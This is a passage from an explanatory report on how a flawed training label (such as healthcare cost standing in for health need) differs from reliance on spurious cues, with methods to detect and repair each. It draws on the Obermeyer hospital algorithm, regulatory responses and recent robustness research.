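Researchers outside the company have not been able to repeat the hospital analysis in full because the patient records are confidential, but Obermeyer and colleagues released their code and a synthetic dataset that imitates the records. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* uses the same case to study how the choice of inputs affects which patients are selected, and accepts the original diagnosis of label bias.

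### Regulation since 2019

New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019, soon after the study appeared. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to either show that the algorithm, sold as Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it. In the letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, they called the results "unlawful in New York", whether or not the company intended them. The state does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

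*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* takes the opposite view, stating that the algorithm had broken no regulator's rule. The letter shows that at least two regulators disagreed, but it only made an allegation and opened an investigation. It did not settle whether the algorithm had broken a rule.

Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* describes broader guidance that New York later issued in a 2024 memo. The memo requires insurers to assess AI systems for unfair discrimination and to look for less biased alternatives when a system disproportionately affects a demographic group. It concerns underwriting and pricing, so it may not cover an algorithm that a hospital uses to offer extra care.

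### Are cost labels still in use?

Obermeyer told the Senate Finance Committee in February 2024 that many of the biased algorithms from the study were still in use (*AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, 2024). He said developers often describe cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs", which makes it hard for a buyer to notice that the label is cost. In his view, the harm extends beyond Black patients, because poorer and rural patients also receive less care than they need.

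Obermeyer's answers to the senators were more cautious. According to the transcript in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care*, he said that no company had publicly disavowed such algorithms and that he had seen no evidence that they had been withdrawn. He didn't know whether Optum was selling the original version or the one he had helped to rebuild. He said that algorithms of this type had affected about 150 million patients a year in 2019. Senator Wyden roughly estimated that 100 million were still subject to discrimination, but Obermeyer replied only that he believed the algorithms were still in use.

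Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is less direct. Bacaj (2026) writes in *Finding the Right Five Percent* that many methods of choosing patients for care management still emphasise past use of care. This measure has the same weakness as cost, because it is low for people who struggle to get treatment. However, Bacaj is an executive at a company in this business, and her description does not establish which labels developers used to train their models. Nobody seems to have published a count of the cost-based algorithms now in use.

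Predicted cost is still important in deciding how much Medicare pays private insurers. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays insurers more for members it expects to need more expensive care, and it estimates those payments from past spending. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) puts annual spending on these plans at more than $450 billion and proposes two algorithms that would distribute the money more fairly. A study reported in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible* (2025) also found that changing the payment formulas could reduce disparities without disrupting the system.

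Cost is a more natural label for setting payments to insurers than for choosing patients, because the payments are supposed to cover the insurers' costs. Expected spending is close to the intended target if the government wants only to reimburse insurers for the care their members are likely to receive. But if it also wants to pay for care that members need and have not been getting, past spending understates the cost of the care those members need, and the label has the same flaw as in the health algorithm.

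## How can one tell which failure has occurred?

When a model makes harmful mistakes, one can usually tell the two failures apart by asking whether a model that perfectly predicted the recorded label, on the cases where it is used, would still do the wrong thing. For the pneumonia classifier the answer is no, because a model that matched every correct diagnosis at a new hospital would be doing its job. For the health algorithm the answer is yes, because a model that predicted every bill to the dollar would still pass over Black patients who were sicker than the White patients it selected.

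The imagined model must be perfect in use, because perfection on the training data does not distinguish the two failures. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) also imagine a perfect model in *No Fair Lunch*, a causal analysis of medical imaging, but they define it as one that makes no errors on its training data. A model could meet that standard with the help of hospital markers.

### Splitting the error in two

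Let x be a description of a case, such as "an X-ray with a marker". Among the cases in the deployment distribution that fit the description, let f(x) be the model's average prediction, m(x) the average recorded label and t(x) the average value of the intended target. Then

f(x) − t(x) = [f(x) − m(x)] + [m(x) − t(x)].

This identity holds for any model because it only subtracts m(x) and adds it back. It is useful because the first bracket is the model's error in predicting the label, and the second is the label's error as a stand-in for the target. A model that predicts the label perfectly reduces the first bracket to zero but leaves the second unchanged.

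In the two-hospital example, 80 per cent of the training X-rays with a marker showed pneumonia, so a model that uses only the marker predicts 0.8. At the third hospital, where every X-ray has the marker, m and t are both 0.2. The total error is (0.8 − 0.2) + (0.2 − 0.2) = 0.6, and all of it comes from the first bracket.

In the cost example, a group 2 patient with five chronic conditions costs $3,000 a year. Suppose we measure cost in thousands of dollars and count each condition as one unit of need, since one condition costs $1,000 in group 1. Then f and m are both 3 and t is 5. The error is (3 − 3) + (3 − 5) = −2, all of it from the second bracket.

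The brackets can also offset each other. The cruder model that predicted $800 per condition gives this patient a 4. Its first bracket is +1, its second is still −2, and its total error is only −1.

The first bracket of the identity contains every kind of error in predicting the label, including errors from overfitting or too little training data, so a large value does not prove that the model relied on a spurious cue. That explanation becomes more likely if the model does well on held-out cases from its training sources but badly in deployment. A small value does not rule out reliance on a cue either, because a cue that stays linked to the label in deployment does not show up in the first bracket.

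The second bracket is harder to measure because the target may be unrecorded or on a different scale from the label. The figure of −2 depends on valuing each condition at $1,000. At group 2's rate of $600 per condition, the group 2 patient's error disappears, but a group 1 patient with three conditions, who also costs $3,000, now has needs valued at $1,800 and an error of +$1,200. Changing the rate moves the error between the groups but doesn't remove it from both. Tests for a flawed label therefore often compare groups of people instead of measuring the size of the error in one group.

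### Why the training data cannot settle it

Suppose 40 per cent of X-rays with a certain shadow are labelled as pneumonia at one hospital, but only 20 per cent are at another. Pneumonia may be rarer at the second hospital, so the shadow more often has some other cause. Or the software that labels the second hospital's images may miss half the cases. The recorded data fit both explanations equally well, but the labels are wrong only in the second.

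Jones and colleagues argue that for any training dataset, one can construct opposing causal accounts that fit the data equally well, and that a model appropriate under one may be inappropriate under another. Choosing between the accounts takes knowledge of how people collected and labelled the data. This work follows causal research such as *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020), which considered the mismatch between a model's development data and the environment where it is used.

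Jones and colleagues classify dataset biases by the point at which a patient's group affects the data. In a *prevalence disparity*, the disease is more common in one group's records. For example, unequal access to dermatology clinics can distort how often skin cancer appears in each racial group's data. In a *presentation disparity*, the same disease looks different in different groups, perhaps because doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound at a later stage. In an *annotation disparity*, the groups are labelled by different criteria. Their example is a language model that extracts diagnoses from radiology reports less accurately in Spanish than in English.

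Only the annotation disparity involves a flawed label. The other two disparities can lead a model to rely on spurious cues, in this case features of the group that stop being informative when referral policies or access to care change. Jones and colleagues suggest looking for an annotation disparity by asking whether similar people in different groups receive different labels. Developers could check this by having the same experts relabel a sample from each group.

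A difference in labelling can be legitimate. Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis, so two patients of different ages with similar scans may correctly receive different diagnoses. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which the model will be used and asking whether the difference would still be there. Answering that question may require a medical ethicist as well as a statistician.

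### New sites and edited inputs

Testing a model at a new site can reveal whether it relies on a spurious cue. If the new site applies the same labelling rules and accuracy is much lower than on held-out data from the training sites, the model's rule has not carried over. But if the new site labels cases differently, accuracy can fall even when the model has not relied on a spurious cue. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated their COVID-19 test with radiologists' readings in place of laboratory results.

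A good result at a new site is harder to interpret, because the cue may have the same link to the label there, or the label may be flawed at both sites. Hospitals across the United States record costs similarly, so a model that predicts cost can perform well at many of them even if cost is a flawed label.

When no suitable site is available, researchers can edit the suspected cue and see whether the prediction changes. A marker is easy to swap, but cues that affect the whole image are harder to edit. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to redraw a chest X-ray as if the rays had passed through the body in the opposite direction. The direction can be related to effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, because patients with severe effusion are less mobile and are more often X-rayed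 lying down.

The researchers simulated ten strengths of the link between view and effusion and trained a classifier at each. Changing the view changed 11 per cent of the classifier's effusion predictions when there was no link and 47 per cent when the link was strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so their growing reliance on the view was hard to detect from AUC.

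Imperfect edits may account for some of the 11 per cent. In a broader evaluation of the generator, a separate classifier detected the new view in over 99 per cent of the edited images, but the original effusion status in only 73 per cent. Some of those mismatches may be the classifier's own mistakes, but if an edit accidentally adds or removes fluid, even a good model should change its prediction. The method also assumes that no unmeasured factor confounds the relations between the image and the edited properties, and Xing and colleagues accept that real data probably violate this assumption. The rise from 11 to 47 per cent is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

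Editing text raises similar problems. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their accepted edits and found that the correct label stayed the same in 94. They also note that an edit can remove several related cues at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes.

Even very predictive patterns sometimes had no effect on the classifiers. The odds of a contradiction were ten times as high when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither of the two classifiers relied on this pattern. The researchers also tested 13 word patterns that predicted whether a review was positive or negative. Removing any one of them while preserving the review's sentiment did not significantly change the classifier's predictions. In that task, emotional words predict the label because they express what the label measures.

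Editing an input can show that a model uses a feature, but not whether the label is right. For example, lowering a patient's past costs would presumably lower the health algorithm's score. This would not be evidence of a spurious cue, since past costs are a sensible basis for predicting future costs.

### Calibration by group

Another way to measure the first bracket is to compare the model's scores with the recorded labels within each group of people in the deployment data. The marker rule fails this check badly at the third hospital, while the health algorithm roughly passes when the label is cost. A failure points to an error in predicting the label, but a model can pass even if the label is a poor proxy.

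A pass is also weaker evidence of accurate prediction than it may appear. Mhasawade and colleagues order three conditions by strength. The strongest is that the model predicts the label as well as possible for each group, given the inputs and group membership. This implies that the model is calibrated within each group, which in turn implies sufficiency, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whatever their group. The reverse implications do not hold. For example, a model that gave every patient the average risk for their group would be calibrated, but it could not distinguish between patients in the same group. A violation of sufficiency is more informative, because it proves that the model is not the best possible predictor for at least one group.

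### Test sets with the same flawed labels

The labels in a held-out test set normally have the same flaw as the training labels, and the test compares the model's predictions only with those labels. A larger test set therefore gives a more precise estimate of how far the predictions differ from the labels, but no information about how far the labels differ from what they are meant to measure.

Flawed test labels can make a model look fairer as it becomes less fair. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) studied models that trace outlines in photographs, using a dataset of 30,000 faces. They shrank the labelled outlines for some of the women, left the men's unchanged, and measured how well the models' outlines overlapped with the labels for each sex.

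| Share of women's outlines shrunk | Gap measured with the altered labels | Gap measured with the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.4 points | 5.5 points |
| 75% | 10.0 points | 17.0 points |

A developer with only the altered labels would have seen a small improvement while the true gap tripled. The altered labels exaggerated the gap in the first row and understated it in the second, so no simple correction would work. Parikh and colleagues call this the "biased ruler effect".

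They also tried to detect the flaw without using the original labels. Their method trains a model on part of the data, applies it to the rest, and flags places where a high-confidence prediction differs from the given label. As the share of shrunken outlines rose from zero to 25 and then 50 per cent, the suspected error rate for women rose from 3.1 to 9.3 and then 15.0 per cent. For men it stayed at about 3 per cent. The method works because the model learns where the boundary should be from the correct outlines. When the researchers shrank every woman's outline, the signal became weaker because the model had learned that shrunken outlines were normal for women.

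This makes the method better suited to finding careless or inconsistent labelling than a badly chosen label. A cost label records cost accurately for every patient, so a model's predictions would be unlikely to conflict with it. The method can also confuse flawed labels with difficult images. On photographs of skin lesions, the rate of suspected errors was 13.9 per cent for lighter skin and 27.2 per cent for darker skin before the researchers had altered anything. Parikh and colleagues recommend treating such results as a possible sign of label bias and confirming them with a small set of verified labels.

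Ceccon and colleagues propose a simpler check, in which one trains a classifier on the available labels and compares its AUC between groups. They expect label bias to make positive and negative cases harder to separate in the disadvantaged group. But the AUC could also be lower if the disease were harder to see in that group, and Jones and colleagues point out that a disease need not be equally predictable in all groups.

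Finding flawed labels in the training data doesn't prove that they caused a model's failure. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, deliberately marked a quarter of one group's positive cases as negative. They did this for 11 combinations of a medical image dataset and a characteristic such as age, sex or race, then tested the resulting models on correct labels. Accuracy did not fall significantly when a classifier's AUC for identifying a patient's group from the images was below 0.9, as it was for sex in photographs of the retina. The harm to the mislabelled group grew as the group became easier to identify. In chest X-rays, for example, a classifier could identify a patient's sex with an AUC of at least 0.98.

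A model that cannot recognise the mislabelled group has to apply one rule to everyone, and in these experiments it learned that rule from mostly correct labels. Its predictions for the group therefore differ from the recorded labels, and in the identity this prediction error offsets the error in the labels.

### A second measurement of the target

To measure the gap between the label and the target, one needs information about the target from a source other than the label. Obermeyer and colleagues used medical records for this. Mhasawade and colleagues investigate when such a second measurement of the target can be trusted.

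The answer depends partly on whether the label is a consequence or a cause of the target. Reconviction is a consequence of reoffending, while blood pressure, which could serve as a label for the risk of a later stroke, is a cause. Blood pressure would be a biased label if, among people with the same blood pressure, one group had more strokes than another. The same definitions apply to a second measurement.

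The table gives Mhasawade and colleagues' main results for a second measurement that is unbiased. A "gap" means that average outcomes differ between groups among people with the same score. The results cover yes-or-no outcomes and a limited set of causal structures.

| Second measurement | Always holds | Holds only under further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| A consequence of the target | If the measurement has a gap, so does the target | If the measurement has no gap, neither does the target |
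| A cause of the target | If the measurement has no gap, neither does the target | If the measurement has a gap, so does the target |

If the number of chronic conditions is an unbiased consequence of poor health, the gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found in those conditions implies a gap in health. Finding no gap would not have ruled out a problem with the algorithm, because a noisy measurement can hide a real difference. Without further assumptions, neither a gap nor the lack of one in a biased measurement shows whether health differs.

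In one simulation, Mhasawade and colleagues generated 10,000 cases with a known target and three labels caused by it. One label was biased, and one of the two unbiased labels was much noisier than the other. A model trained on the biased label had no gap when tested on that label, but it had a gap on the target and on both unbiased labels. The gap was smaller on the noisier unbiased label. A model trained on the target had no gap on either unbiased label but had one on the biased label. Evaluating the models on the biased label would therefore have favoured the wrong one.

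They also used the synthetic version of the health algorithm's data, which covers 48,784 patient-years. They trained two models to predict spending, one without race as an input and one with it. With the first model, White patients had higher costs than Black patients at the same score, while Black patients had more chronic conditions. Adding race equalised costs at the 55th percentile, the hospital's threshold for a doctor's review, but widened the gap in chronic conditions. A developer who looked only at cost might have counted this as a successful repair.

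The identity explains why. The model that did not use race as an input overestimated Black patients' costs relative to White patients' costs, which partly offset the label's understatement of Black patients' needs. Adding race removed the overestimate but not the flaw in the label.

This approach's weakness is that it requires knowing that the second measurement is unbiased. Mhasawade and colleagues assume this for chronic conditions, even though these may be undercounted. They leave open how to identify a biased label when no unbiased measurement exists.

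### Outcomes a model should not predict

Sometimes developers cannot reliably measure the target but can name something the model should not be predicting. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) develops a statistical test for such cases. The term *discriminant validity* comes from psychological measurement, where, for example, a questionnaire about depression should not measure anxiety equally well.

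The test requires at least one permitted outcome, which is a reasonable stand-in for the target, and one impermissible outcome, such as race. The steps are as follows:

1. For each outcome, use a separate set of cases to convert the model's score into a probability of that outcome.
2. On the evaluation cases, calculate the error for each outcome with a measure such as log loss, which gives a heavy penalty for assigning a low probability to what actually happened.
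3. Test whether the errors are larger for the impermissible outcome than for the permitted ones. With one permitted outcome, the test uses the difference between the two errors in each case. With several, it ranks the errors within each case and compares the impermissible outcome's average rank with the ranks produced by random shuffling.

The starting assumption is that the model predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well as the permitted ones. If there is enough evidence to reject this assumption, the model passes. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the model may have the problem or the sample may be too small to show that it doesn't.

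Coston applied the test to a model that uses law students' admission test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7 per cent of students, but did not pass for race, which was the best-predicted for 91 per cent.

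That last figure is less striking than it looks, because the data classify 93 per cent of the students as White. After the first step, a score with no information about race would give every student a 93 per cent chance of being White, which is a log loss of only 0.07 on each White student. An uninformative prediction of above-median grades gives every student a 50 per cent chance, which is a loss of 0.69. The loss for race could therefore easily be lower than the loss for first-year grades for most students, even if the model had learned nothing about race. Coston's recalibration, which is meant to put the outcomes on a common scale, does not remove this advantage.

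The AUC is better evidence because it does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race and 0.63 for first-year grades, which Coston had trained the model to predict, so the concern about race is justified. But the test also did not rule out the same concern about a second model, which Coston had trained to conceal race. That model's score had a correlation of only 0.10 with race, lower than with any of the permitted outcomes, so the high proportion of White students may explain the second model's test result.

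The second application used data from Broward County, Florida, to test COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Re-arrest within two years was the permitted outcome, and being under 25 and being Black were the impermissible ones. The score did not pass for either, though it came very close for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025. Coston warns that even a clear pass would not have shown that re-arrest is a good measure of crime, because the test does not check the permitted outcome.

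An inconclusive result doesn't identify the type of failure either. A model might predict race because its labels record past discrimination, or because race happened to be linked to correct labels in the training data. The health algorithm was good at predicting cost, so it could well have passed if cost had been the permitted outcome and race the impermissible one. The test could expose its flaw only if high cost were the impermissible outcome and poor health the permitted one, which again requires a separate measurement of health.

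## What repairs reliance on a spurious cue, and does it help when the label is wrong?

Most repairs for reliance on a spurious cue either break the cue's link to the label in the training data or penalise the model for using the cue. Developers measure the success of both kinds of repair against the recorded label, so these repairs do little to help when the label itself is flawed.

### Varying and balancing the data

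In the two-hospital example, more X-rays from hospitals A and B would not help, because 80 per cent of those with a marker would still show pneumonia. Suppose the developers instead add 1,000 X-rays from the third hospital, where every image has the marker and 20 per cent of patients are ill. The marker now appears on 1,000 ill patients and 1,000 healthy ones, so its presence is no longer a sign of pneumonia. The link is weaker but remains, because the marker's absence still suggests that a patient is healthy. Only 20 per cent of the X-rays without a marker show pneumonia.

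Balancing the original data does remove it. The 2,000 X-rays fall into four combinations of cue and label.

| | Pneumonia | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 800 | 200 |
| No marker | 200 | 800 |

If the developers keep 200 X-rays from each combination of marker and illness, half of the patients with a marker are ill, and so are half of those without one. A rule based only on the marker is now right 50 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A rule based only on the sign in the lungs is still right 80 per cent of the time. The best model for the balanced data ignores the marker and estimates the risk at 80 per cent for patients with the sign and 20 per cent for those without it.

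Those estimates are too high for the third hospital, because a fifth of its patients are ill, compared with half in the balanced data. A hospital that knows how common pneumonia is among its own patients can correct the estimates with Bayes' rule.

Keeping 200 X-rays from each combination throws away 1,200 of the 2,000. Developers can instead keep all 2,000 and count each X-ray from the two rare combinations four times. Either way, they must know what the cue is and which images contain it.

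### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, leaves the data alone and changes the training objective. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. Group DRO minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of [ max over g of E[ℓ(m(X; θ), Y) | group g] ].

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and each group g is one combination of cue and label. Training repeatedly shifts weight towards the groups with the highest loss and then updates θ.

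On the original two-hospital data, rules based on the marker and on the lung sign are equally accurate on average. But the marker rule is right about everyone in the two common combinations and wrong about everyone in the two rare ones, so its *worst-group accuracy* (accuracy on the combination it handles worst) is zero. The lung-sign rule is right 80 per cent of the time in all four, so group DRO selects it.

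### Retraining the last layer

An image network has a feature extractor, which turns the image into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which predicts the label from a weighted sum of those numbers. A network that classifies birds by their backgrounds often still extracts useful features of the bird. Developers can therefore freeze the extractor and retrain only the last layer on a small balanced dataset. Only this small dataset needs labels showing which examples contain the cue.

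Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, tried a variant that does not need balanced data for the diagnosis of interest. They wanted to diagnose heart failure in a dataset of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. To make age a spurious cue, they selected training data in which every patient with heart failure was at least 63 and every patient without it was younger. In the test data, age and heart failure were unrelated.

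Researchers first trained a network on two large public collections of chest X-rays, then trained it to detect pneumonia in data where pneumonia was not linked to age. They then froze its feature extractor and trained a new last layer on the skewed heart failure data. The AUC was 0.84 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.92), compared with 0.66 (0.54 to 0.77) for a network whose layers had all been trained on the skewed data. The test set had only 111 patients, and the confidence intervals were wide.

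Although the last layer still learned from data in which age predicted the diagnosis perfectly, the method helped because the extractor had learned its features from a task in which age was not a shortcut. When Jabbour and colleagues introduced an artificial cue and linked it strongly to pneumonia as well, most of the benefit disappeared if the cue was easy to detect. The method also requires two diagnoses that share visible features, and the researchers tested only one cue at a time.

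### Editing one cue and strengthening another

Developers can also edit the cue during training so that it no longer matches the label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) studied a watermark cue in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. In ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers put a similar watermark on every test image, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1 to 49.4 per cent.

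Networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images lost less accuracy, but they all lost some. Some of the larger collections also contain watermarked pictures of cartons, so the watermark could still help predict the label. Adding watermarks to random training images worked better. Retraining a network's last layer this way reduced the loss of accuracy from about 25 points to 6.

But images contain many cues, and suppressing one can increase reliance on another. To measure this, Li, Evtimov and colleagues made pictures of cars for models to classify as urban (such as sedans) or country (such as trucks). Each picture also had an urban or country background and an object such as a fire hydrant (urban) or a cow (country). In the training data, the background and the object each matched the car 95 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the models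 lost when these cues did not match the car.

| Training method | Cues labelled in training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Neither | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Even when the background is made useless as a cue, the object still matches the car in 95 per cent of the training images, so a model can still gain by relying on the object. Giving group DRO labels for both cues greatly reduced the problem, but retraining only the last layer with the same labels still left a loss of 45 points when both cues were mismatched.

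Some methods, such as JTT, try to do without cue labels. JTT trains a model briefly, assumes that the examples it gets wrong have the rare combinations of cue and label, and trains a second model with extra weight on those examples. In one experiment, the network learned to use the background before the object, so the result depended on when the first stage ended. Ending it after one pass through the data reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object, while ending it after two passes did the reverse.

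The researchers' own method trains a separate last layer for each kind of edit, along with a classifier that sets each layer's weight for a given image. It reduced the three losses in the table to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It needs no cue labels, but developers have to know which kinds of cue to edit.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to find the rare combinations without any information about the cue. *ShortcutProbe* looks for features shared by examples that the model puts in the same class but that come from different classes. It then retrains the last layer so that those features no longer support the prediction.

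Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, present a method called NSF. It averages the extracted features of each class and picks out examples that are closer to another class's average than to their own. A waterbird photographed on land, for example, may be closer to the average landbird. NSF then learns to rescale the features so that these examples and the rest of their class move closer together, and trains a new last layer.

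NSF works only if the cue is strong enough. In the paper's mathematical model, the cue matches the label in a share ρ of examples and is B times as strong as the genuine feature. The rare combinations can be separated if (2ρ − 1)B² > 1. With ρ = 0.8, as in the two-hospital example, B must be at least about 1.3.

*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a method called CHORD. It also looks for unusual examples in the features of several other networks, because a cue that is hard to isolate in one network may stand out in another. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on four standard tests. The spurious cue is the background in images of landbirds and waterbirds, gender when classifying hair colour in photographs of faces, negation in MNLI's sentence pairs, and the mention of a demographic group when detecting toxic comments.

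| Method | Cue labels needed | Birds | Hair colour | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 72.6 | 47.2 | 68.1 | 57.1 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation data | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |
| ShortcutProbe (2025) | None | 90.8 | 83.4 | 74.3 | 79.9 |
| NSF (2025) | None | 91.1 | 84.3 | 73.1 | 79.5 |
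| CHORD (2026) | None | 93.1 | 89.1 | 75.3 | 80.5 |

These figures come from the CHORD paper, which uses the better of the published result and its own reproduction for each rival method. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but all the methods do much better than ordinary training. Methods that don't need cue labels now perform about as well as methods that use them, except on sentence pairs, where group DRO is still the best.

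On CheXpert, a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 31.2 to 71.4 per cent, and group DRO, which used cue labels, reached 74.5 per cent. Average accuracy fell from 89.8 per cent to 81.6 with CHORD and 78.9 with group DRO. Some loss is expected when a cue is useful for most test cases.

### Applying these methods to a flawed label

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with the recorded label, so a method can score well in every group by reproducing the label's errors.

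In the earlier example of two equally ill groups of 600 patients, suppose the label is whether a patient costs at least $3,000 a year. A model given diagnoses and past bills can predict this label perfectly for both groups, so its worst-group accuracy is 100 per cent. Group DRO then has no errors to reduce, and balancing the four combinations of group and label does not change which predictions are correct, so the model still gives group 2 only a third of the places.

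Collecting more data can make matters worse. In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label next. Some versions choose examples expected to make the model fairer. Li and colleagues point out that these methods treat the recorded label as a "gold standard".

Their first experiment used American census data from 1994, labelled by whether each person earned more than $50,000. To simulate a different intended target, such as what people deserved to earn given their skills, they changed enough women's labels from negative to positive so that women and men had the same share of positives. They trained models on the original labels, starting with 10 people and adding up to 200 more, and tested them on both the original and the changed labels.

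The model was more accurate for women than for men when judged by the original labels, and the gap narrowed as the algorithm collected data. But when judged by the simulated target, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. An algorithm that prioritizes the group with the lower measured accuracy would therefore have prioritized men. One of the five selection methods also looked the fairest by the original labels but was the least fair by the simulated target.

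The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment, which used 1,471 Twitter posts that people had labelled as offensive or not. For each post, they used the label from the available annotator who was most biased against African American English, and they compared the results with more carefully produced labels. This choice of labels was a deliberate worst case, and the census target was artificial, so the experiments show that extra data can widen a gap but not how often it does.

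### Extra weight on mislabelled examples

JTT and similar methods have another problem when labels contain random errors. The examples a model gets wrong include mislabeled ones as well as those with rare combinations of cue and label.

Suppose 5 per cent of the labels in the two-hospital training set are wrong at random, and JTT's first model uses only the marker. Its predictions disagree with 460 labels, of which 380 are correct labels for patients from the rare combinations and 80 are wrong. Wrong labels therefore make up 17 per cent of the examples that get extra weight, compared with 5 per cent of the whole dataset. If 20 per cent of all labels are wrong, half of the 640 disagreements come from wrong labels. The lung sign then matches the label in only half of the examples that get extra weight, so the second model learns nothing about the sign from those examples.

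*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) added random label errors to the bird and hair colour data and found that JTT gave its extra weight mainly to the mislabelled examples. *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (2023) added label errors to MNLI and found that JTT did poorly even when few labels were wrong.

Knowing which group each example belongs to does not necessarily solve the problem. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) trained a model on two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, with 20 per cent of the labels in one of the large groups switched. That group always had the highest loss because the model could not fit its wrong labels. Group DRO, which prioritises the group with the highest loss, therefore trained only on that group and neglected the small one it should have protected.

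A carefully labelled reference set can help when other labels are wrong. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses such a set, with known groups, to decide how much weight to give the remaining examples. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40 per cent of those examples had wrong labels.

These experiments used random errors, which are hard for a model to predict. A model can predict costs well, so giving extra weight to high-loss examples would not fix the flaw in a cost label, though it would not necessarily amplify it. A reference set would help only if it recorded patients' health.

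### When a fairness constraint can undo label bias

Under some conditions, a model trained on biased labels can still learn the right classifier if training enforces a constraint called *equal opportunity*. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove this in *Recovering from Biased Data*. The constraint requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group among people with a positive label.

Their proof makes several assumptions about an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B:

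- The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in both, with its errors spread at random. The two groups therefore have the same true share of positives.
- Group A's labels are correct. In group B, each truly positive person has the same chance ν of a negative label, whatever their other features, and nobody has a false positive label.
- The training data are unlimited, and the classifier can use group membership or infer it.

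If group B makes up a share r of the population, training with the constraint recovers the best classifier when

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0.

Suppose group B is a quarter of the population, η is 0.1 and ν is 0.6. Among the people in group B whom the best classifier would accept, 90 per cent are truly positive, but only 36 per cent have a positive label. Ordinary training would therefore reject everyone in group B. Under the constraint, a classifier that rejected everyone in group B would also have to reject everyone in group A, which would cause many errors on correctly labelled people. The left side of the inequality is 0.53, so the constraint recovers the best classifier.

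The constraint works because the people in group B who still have positive labels are a random sample of its truly positive people, so a classifier accepts the same share of them as it would if the labels were correct. *Equalized odds*, a stricter constraint, also requires the classifier to accept the same share of people with negative labels in each group. It fails here because the best classifier accepts some people in group B who were wrongly labeled negative.

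*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other data distributions and types of classifier, provided the most accurate classifier is already fair and meets a robustness condition.

Equal shares of true positives are plausible in some settings. Blum and Stangl give the example of crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. The assumption that label errors are unrelated to people's other features is harder to justify, and without it the constraint can fail to help, as in the cost example. Suppose the intended target is having at least three chronic conditions. The two groups have the same number of truly positive patients, but the cost label misses half of those in group 2, namely all the patients with three or four conditions and none of those with five or six. A perfect cost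 predictor accepts every patient with a positive label in both groups, so it already satisfies equal opportunity and the constraint changes nothing. If the label had missed a random half of group 2's positive patients instead, the left side of the inequality would have been 0.5, and the constraint would have recovered the right classifier.

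## What repairs a wrong label, and when does removing inputs help?

The most direct fix for a wrong label is to train the model on a better one. When developers have no better label, removing some inputs can bring the predictions closer to the intended target, even though they then match the recorded label less accurately.

### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues compared labels using the hospital's records. They trained three models in the same way on the same two-thirds of the data, again leaving race out of the inputs. One model predicted a patient's total costs in the following year, one predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. Among the remaining patients, they then looked at the 3 per cent whom each model scored highest. The table shows how much of each outcome these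 patients accounted for, and what share of them were Black.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
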